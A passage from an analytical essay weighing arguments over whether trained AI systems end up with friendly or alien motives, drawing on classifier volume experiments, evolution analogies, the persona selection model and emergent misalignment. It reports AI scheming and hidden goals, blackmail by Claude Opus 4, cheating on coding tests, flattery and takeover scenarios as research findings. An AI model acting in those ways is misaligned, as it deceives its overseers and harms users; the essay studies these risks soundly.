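| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Base | 31.7 | 58.8 (27.1) | 56.3 (24.6) |
| | | Deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 (21.2) | 49.9 (17.5) |
| | | Wider | 33.4 | 61.2 (27.8) | 59.0 (25.6) |
| | 300 | Base | 62.1 | 76.5 (14.4) | 69.4 (7.3) |
| | | Deeper | 61.5 | 72.8 (11.3) | 67.6 (6.1) |
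| | | Wider | 62.0 | 77.5 (15.5) | 76.9 (14.9) |
| | 600 | Base | 67.3 | 76.4 (9.1) | 75.7 (8.4) |
| | | Deeper | 65.6 | 71.0 (5.4) | 72.4 (6.8) |
| | | Wider | 68.1 | 79.6 (11.5) | 79.8 (11.7) |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the data grow. Its average lead falls from 26.8 points with 30 examples to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. All twelve leads shrink between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, eight shrink and four grow, but the accuracy of trained networks varies by several points from run to run, so the increases may be noise.

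The shrinkage is less clear if we compare error rates. On MNIST with 30 examples, a random base network gets 71.5% of the test images wrong and one trained by GD gets 41.3% wrong, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 examples, the figures are 25% and 11.5%, a ratio of 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Some of the narrowing on MNIST may only reflect that both methods are getting closer to 100% accuracy.

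Random sampling still does surprisingly well. With only 30 examples, three for each category, it gets about 30% of new images right, compared with 10% for guessing. With 600, it gets between 66% and 77%. Gradient descent did better in every case, and these experiments don't show whether its lead would disappear with more data. Pakman and colleagues also warn that their networks differ from the usual ones, which have continuous weights, and that they weren't trying to model large-scale training.

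### From pictures to motives

For small classifiers, these experiments let us measure which behaviours are common instead of choosing by intuition whether to count functions, programs or parameters. We can draw parameters as developers do, see which behaviours come up, and check how far the results of training differ from those of the random draw. Drawing parameters predicts test accuracy much better than counting functions does, but it is still inaccurate when there are few examples.

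These experiments test whether networks can label pictures correctly, answer yes-or-no questions or solve similar small tasks, using test examples from the same source as the training examples. They don't measure friendliness, so a network with good test accuracy could still scheme, or fail in a new situation as the CoinRun agent did.

In principle, the formula for P(A)/P(B) could compare honest models (A) with schemers (B), but current methods are far too coarse to measure both ratios. Hubinger's ten-bit disadvantage for honest models is only about three orders of magnitude. When Scherlis and Belrose estimate a single network's volume, their individual samples differ by thousands or even millions of orders of magnitude. We would also need the total volume of all honest models and of all schemers, and a way to tell which networks belong in which group. Researchers could sort the classifiers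 by checking their answers against labelled pictures, but nobody has comparable labels for motives.

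## Minds trained on human text

The networks in the volume experiments learned to label pictures or solve other small tasks. The AI systems that people worry about learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers then adjust them to act as helpful assistants. Critics of the argument from mind design space think this makes the size of the space irrelevant, because most of it is far from anything developers build.

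### Searching from existing minds

Gyges gives the fullest version of this objection, arguing that since developers start from human data and earlier systems, we should ask which paths through the space of minds they can take from there and whether they know enough to choose a good one.

Gyges finds the same mistake elsewhere in computer science. The No Free Lunch theorems prove that any two optimisation methods do equally well when we average over all possible problems. It would be wrong to conclude that no method beats guessing in practice, because the problems people want to solve resemble each other, and methods that exploit the resemblance work well. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, illustrating this with a fifteen-minute conversation that has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges replies that almost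 all of these are nonsense that no algorithm is likely to produce. Autocorrect on a phone also has far more options than it could check one by one, and it works by avoiding that search.

This objection replaces the uniform measure in the formula for P(U given M) with the training-induced one. Minds that no developer could reach get almost no weight, so the probability depends on the mix of friendly and unfriendly minds among those that developers can reach. We need a separate reason to think that mix is good, and Gyges offers two. The data are full of human ideas, and people can study each system before they build the next, so it is hard to see how a series of small steps could suddenly go wrong. Gyges accepts that this could happen if researchers badly misjudged the size of a step or how well they understood their existing systems.

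Small steps are only reassuring if someone notices the mistakes. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of acquiring bad motives that nobody detects and that later generations inherit. Over 20 generations, the chance of this happening at least once is about 18%. If better tests caught nine in ten of these cases, it would fall to about 2%. Gyges rightly points out that a civil engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. But a scheming AI, unlike a weak bridge, would try to look safe during an inspection.

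Gyges also accuses Yudkowsky and his colleagues of inconsistency, because they want people to stop building more powerful AI and make humans cleverer instead, for example by genetic engineering. Gyges suspects that they recognise the structure in the space around human minds but overlook it in the space around AIs. Their position can be consistent, though, because enhanced people would still have human brains, which is roughly why MIRI's primer made an exception for brain emulations. To hold this position, Yudkowsky has to argue that training on human text doesn't pass on human motives in the same way, and he can't do that by counting minds.

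### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares make that argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar as an individual. Predicting them doesn't make her drunk. Repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would probably keep her sober, because if she were drunk she might confuse one patron with another. Similarly, a network that predicts what people write about their psychedelic trips shouldn't itself think like someone on drugs, because it might then predict that an English speaker will continue in Chinese.

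Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why people are a misleading comparison. We can predict what an angry friend will do by letting ourselves feel a little angry and seeing what we would do. This works because we have the same kind of brain as our friend. A network starts out with nothing like a human brain, so they don't expect it to predict anger by becoming angry.

This causal argument is about which changes to a network improve its predictions. It is convincing about drunkenness, which makes prediction harder, but less so about kindness, since a kind actress can predict drunks as well as a cruel one. Training for prediction may not make a network kind, but there is no obvious reason it would remove kindness either. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that behind the mask is "something unknown, and something that isn't very human-like at all", but their argument supports the first claim better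 than the second.

A good reason to expect human-like behaviour from a language model is that people write the text it is trained on, so a network that continues the text well has to produce the sort of thing a person would write. Critics also point out that the data are full of human values, but that doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the data are also full of facts about clouds and nobody expects a language model to behave like a cloud.

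Yudkowsky and Soares return to the counting argument on the supplement's page *If AIs are trained on human data*. They agree that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say it doesn't help much. Similarly, a million monkeys at typewriters would have an astronomically better chance of producing the first act of *Hamlet*, with their spelling corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but their chances would still be hopeless.

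A monkey typing at random on 27 keys has about a 1 in 10 to the power of 143,000 chance of producing a particular text of 100,000 characters. Even for 10,000 characters, the chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 14,300. But a language model that has seen "To be, or not to be" thousands of times will complete it almost every time, so training on human text can make a nearly impossible output almost certain. Training rewards the network for getting the words of *Hamlet* right. We would have to look at the training to know whether it also rewards the network for having good motives, or only for describing them.

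Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a complicated tangle of machinery drives these systems, and they think human concepts may get caught up in it without the AI pursuing them in the way we mean. They mention chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. They add that caring in exactly the right way is "a narrow target". This is again a claim about how few of the possible ways of caring are right, and we can infer little from it about how often developers would miss.

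Another page of the supplement discusses why an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue. There, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and most likely it has many such preferences. As with the networks that pass training, we can't tell which motives training favours just by listing the ones that would fit. To address that question, they turn to evolution.

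### What evolution trained us to do

Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and they did. But most people today don't want as many children as possible. When sperm and egg banks opened, people didn't compete to donate, although a donor could have hundreds of offspring. Soares gave another example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, but now that people have invented foods like Oreos, it often leads them to eat badly. He expects an AI's helpfulness to diverge from what its developers wanted in much the same way once the AI has more options.

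Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll in which a shady superbeing offers to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year, for $1. Of more than 1,500 people, 48.9% refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% accepted. They equate the offer with having 21,739 children, which is about a million divided by 46 chromosomes. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right number is about 43,478, which makes the refusals even stranger if people are expected to maximize the spread of their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since some people may have distrusted the superbeing.

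Unlike the barn example, this describes a mechanism by which a process that selects for results can produce motives that match those results only in familiar conditions. But one case can't show how often this happens, and the forecast depends on AI training resembling evolution in the relevant way.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, think gradient descent resembles learning in a human brain more than it resembles evolution. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that natural selection can only change the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. People can learn values from those around them, so someone brought up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very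 probably condemn it too.

Their criticism weakens the analogy considerably, but direct access to a network's parameters doesn't give us direct access to its motives. Gradient descent could adjust every parameter of the CoinRun agent, yet the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. The child in their example also has a human brain, which may be unusually good at picking up the values of the people around it. We can't assume that a network picks up values the same way.

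The analogy has another problem. As Carlsmith (2025) notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. AIs learn early on, from human text, what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean. Under the universal prior, a short instruction to do what people want had to refer to a concept the mind hadn't learned yet. A language model already has that concept when developers train it to be an assistant. Carlsmith admits that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the AI's motives.

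In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges holds a stronger version of this view. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that human values are fairly simple to compute and that a model learns them almost automatically while learning about the world, because people love to discuss them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI wouldn't know what we value, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would know and still pursue something else.

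Selective breeding may be a closer comparison than natural selection, because breeders look at the animals and keep the ones they like. Breeders have made dogs much friendlier than wolves. But no breeder has had to judge how a dog would behave if it became cleverer than its owner.

### Would a good imitation take over the world?

An AI that only imitated people would be easier to predict. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained this way would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that took over and allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, which its training discourages.

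The obvious weakness in the first part is that nobody has ever been able to take total control, so the data don't show what people would do if they could. Some would surely be tempted. The second part is more reassuring, though "very few" doesn't mean none, and people can do a great deal of harm without causing extinction.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments. In one, David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of what people do than "achieve this goal as a human would". An imitator might then learn to plan optimally, and the optimal plan might start with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned like that, even when working very hard, and that a system clever enough to take over should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning.

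Another argument, from Yudkowsky, is that a system that can simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan, and that this planner may discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner produces a list of actions, such as emails to send, and nothing happens unless something carries them out. Inside an imitator, the list only helps to predict what a person would do next. This reply is fair for a system that only makes predictions, but it is weaker when a company connects the system to an email account and asks it to get things done.

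Cohen and Hutter answer Hubinger by considering how training would change a network that contained a schemer. To imitate people well, the network needs a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the scheming part only has to let that answer through. In the television series *The Crown*, the new queen complains that her job is too easy because she never makes decisions, and her mother replies that it is hard to have power and not use it. Cohen and Hutter think a rock could do the queen's job just as well. They likewise expect training to replace the scheming part with something simpler, or to put its parameters to better use.

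They concede that this depends on how the network works, and that it gets more complicated if the scheming part shares parameters with the imitating part. Hubinger expects a schemer to reuse the planning machinery that every capable model needs, so the disagreement is about how much the two parts would share. Researchers could study the amount of sharing in real networks, but not the number of Pascals.

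Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. They think that long-term planning agents trained this way could well cause extinction, and that governments should restrict them. Developers train current assistants first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only the first stage.

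### The network and the character

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours the view that we are talking to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. This differs from the discussion so far, which has treated the trained network as the mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates he considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of it spread over several machines, and a thread, which ties together the computation behind one conversation. Chalmers says the entities he favours have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss their behaviour without first deciding whether they have real mental states.

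*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares one mind running on several machines to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on computers around the world. The cart is real and holds your shopping, even though no single machine contains it. Congdon thinks it is fruitless to look for the physical location of the thing we talk to.

The choice matters if we want to count minds. Suppose a network takes part in a million conversations. It plays a friendly assistant in 999,000 of them. In the other 1,000, users have talked it into playing the same hostile character.

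| What counts as one mind | Friendly | Total | Share friendly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The network | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0% or 100% |
| The character | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The conversation | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A customer would probably care most about the last row. Someone predicting what the system would do with much more power needs to know why it plays each character and whether it would keep playing the friendly one.

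If the mind is the network, we have to ask which parameter settings training produces. If it is the character, the relevant space consists of the characters, real or fictional, that a network can learn from human writing. We should expect far fewer alien minds in that space, but plenty of liars, bullies and murderers, because people often write about them.

Some people think a character is too insubstantial to be a mind. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, asks whether it could ever make sense to call such agents conscious if they are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour, "merely" role-playing. He draws on Wittgenstein's remark that we attribute sensations only to living human beings and to what behaves like them. Role play can matter for friendliness even if the AI isn't conscious, because an AI that plays a thief while connected to a bank account could steal real money.

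*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author and the Assistant to one of its characters. For example, in a story, Linda might ask David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, the network has to represent what both of them know and want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think it is sensible to talk about the beliefs and goals of such characters.

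According to the rival Shoggoth view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the network is like a simulation with the Assistant as a person inside it, and the simulation only works out what the Assistant would probably do. They are unsure how completely the Assistant explains an AI's behaviour and say this could change in future systems.

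Their evidence includes a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model added that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this. Making paperclips is a standard example of an alien goal in human writing about AI takeover, so the model probably picked the sort of goal that an AI in a story would have.

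### One bad habit and a new character

Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying result in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained language models to write insecure code for simple programming tasks. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues describe a related case in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States had 38 states.

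Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is less likely to be an honest, competent assistant and more likely to be malicious. Someone who uses archaic bird names may well be living in the nineteenth century.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network starts with a 97% probability that the Assistant is honest and competent, a 2% probability that it is careless and a 1% probability that it is malicious. When asked for ordinary code, the honest and competent character writes insecure code 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 50%. We multiply each character's starting probability by its chance of producing the insecure example, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

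| Character | At the start | After one insecure example | After two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest and competent | 97.0% | 51.9% | 2.9% |
| Careless | 2.0% | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| Malicious | 1.0% | 26.7% | 73.6% |

If the customer instead asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and all three characters are equally willing to write it, the example is no longer evidence of who wrote it, and the percentages stay at 97, 2 and 1. Researchers have tried something similar, which they call inoculation prompting. They trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, and the resulting models didn't become broadly misaligned.

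Training doesn't literally follow this calculation, but Marks and colleagues have other evidence that a network draws conclusions about the character it plays. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

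These results are hard to predict by counting the behaviours that fit the training data, because so many combinations fit. For example, a model could write insecure code and stay pleasant about everything else. Training seems to favour combinations that make sense for a single character. Developers might therefore get a generally good character by teaching a few good habits, but accidentally rewarding a bad habit could make the whole character worse.

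Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding a positive update, "albeit a minor one", on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They doubt that the network's concept of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. It may, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They also think the network may not reliably act on the concept, since a little training is enough to make it profess either virtue or vice. They want to know what drives the machinery that chooses the mask. The experiments with insecure code show how to change the mask, but not whether the machinery behind it has aims of its own.

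The same disagreement comes up over ordinary misbehaviour. The book's supplement lists six kinds of evidence for "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery by ChatGPT, and Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are distinctly human. They also say that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

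They are right that these examples don't support alien motives in particular. But people have done almost everything at some point, so a "human drives" theory can explain nearly any misbehaviour after the fact. Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. A commenter under their essay thought alien preferences were a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent would also pose a high risk of disaster. A human-like AI can be unfriendly, as the cruel emulation was.

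Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly conversation in everyday use is weak evidence, because developers train AIs to seem friendly. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* recommends looking at strange and high-pressure situations instead. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. Most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but we don't assume the cookies are poisoned without specific evidence. The comparison works partly because we have a lot of experience with coworkers who share food. We have much less experience with AIs that could harm people and get away with it.

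### Concepts in common

Researchers can also test how alien a network is by looking inside it. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks the network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a network before it becomes an assistant typically still work on it afterwards. This suggests that later training mostly reuses concepts the network learned from human text.

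The Assistant also shares features with the people in that text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found features that were active when a passage showed someone being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they added one of these features to the network's activity, the Assistant behaved that way too, which shows that the features help cause its behaviour.

Carlsmith takes some comfort from such findings but warns of serious selection effects, since researchers may mostly notice the concepts they can recognise. He adds that some concepts are useful to anyone who wants to understand the world, so it is less surprising that networks and people share them. Sharing these concepts also tells us less about a network's motives. A doctor and a poisoner can both understand the human body in detail, and a network with our concept of honesty could use it to lie more convincingly.

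Networks that share many of our concepts can still apply them differently. Carlsmith's example is image classifiers, which make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. He suggests judging an AI's motives the same way, by whether the differences lead to disaster in situations it actually meets.

### Adding rewards

Reinforcement learning further shapes these systems after they learn to predict human text. The score it uses may differ from what developers want, so developers commonly penalise the systems for straying too far from the original text predictor, as measured by KL divergence. They hope the systems will pursue rewards without doing anything the people in the data wouldn't do.

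Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this precaution can fail with an advanced agent. As a rough, invented example, suppose a trusted person would take some drastic step once in a trillion times. A predictor that has never seen the person in this situation can't be that certain, and may put the chance at one in a thousand. If the agent takes the step every time, its penalty is about 10 bits, whereas with an accurate model of the person it would have been about 40. A reward worth 20 bits would outweigh the smaller penalty but not the larger one.

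Today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way the theory describes, but Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their result is about what an agent learns to do for rewards, so it applies even if the original predictor faithfully modeled decent people.

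Some evidence also suggests that current systems mostly try to do what people ask. *Alignment will happen by default* discusses an experiment in which a model could engage in insider trading. The model almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. This suggests that the model had no strong aim of its own in that situation. But developers who relied on forbidding each bad action would have to think of them all in advance, and a model that breaks the law whenever someone encourages it isn't especially friendly. Another optimistic essay, *Alignment is proven tractable*, calls alignment in language models "incredibly brittle" and notes that they only have to behave until the conversation ends and their memory resets.

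Reinforcement learning may also explain some of the alien drives on the list that Barnett and colleagues discuss, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks. A random goal would be unlikely to involve passing coding tests, but training that rewards passing them could easily produce that goal. The cheating therefore doesn't suggest that developers are drawing minds at random. It also doesn't suggest that training on human text makes AIs safe by default, since Claude was trained on plenty of human text and still cheated.

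### How human do safe motives have to be?

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, thinks an AI could have quite alien motives and still be safe. He finds it plausible that if we really understood current AIs, their motives would seem very strange to us. But he thinks such motives would be disastrous in what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one with permission to reshape the whole future as it sees fit. Even a small error in its aims could leave a world with almost nothing of value to us.

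Developers don't have to build that. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, deceive people or escape. This depends on their motives about which actions to take, rather than on what they want the distant future to be like. An AI might refuse to deceive anyone because of a habit that no human shares, and it would still be safe if the habit held in every dangerous situation it actually faced. This is another reason an alien mind might not be unfriendly. MIRI claimed that almost any aim leads a superintelligence to take resources, and Carlsmith is looking for AIs that reject that option.

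He knows the usual objections, including that an AI with some long-term aims may look for the nearest strategy its rules don't forbid. A discussion under *Foom and Doom 2* considers the possibility that, as an AI reflects on what it wants, its preferences about future outcomes will gradually overpower its preferences about how to act. Alien motives would also make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. These are all claims about what happens inside a capable AI, and they could be true even if friendly minds were very common in mind design space.

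Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He thinks AIs that follow instructions about as reliably as those of late 2025 could do a great deal of useful safety research. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than we are. If we ever have to do so, he wants us to stop as soon as we can.
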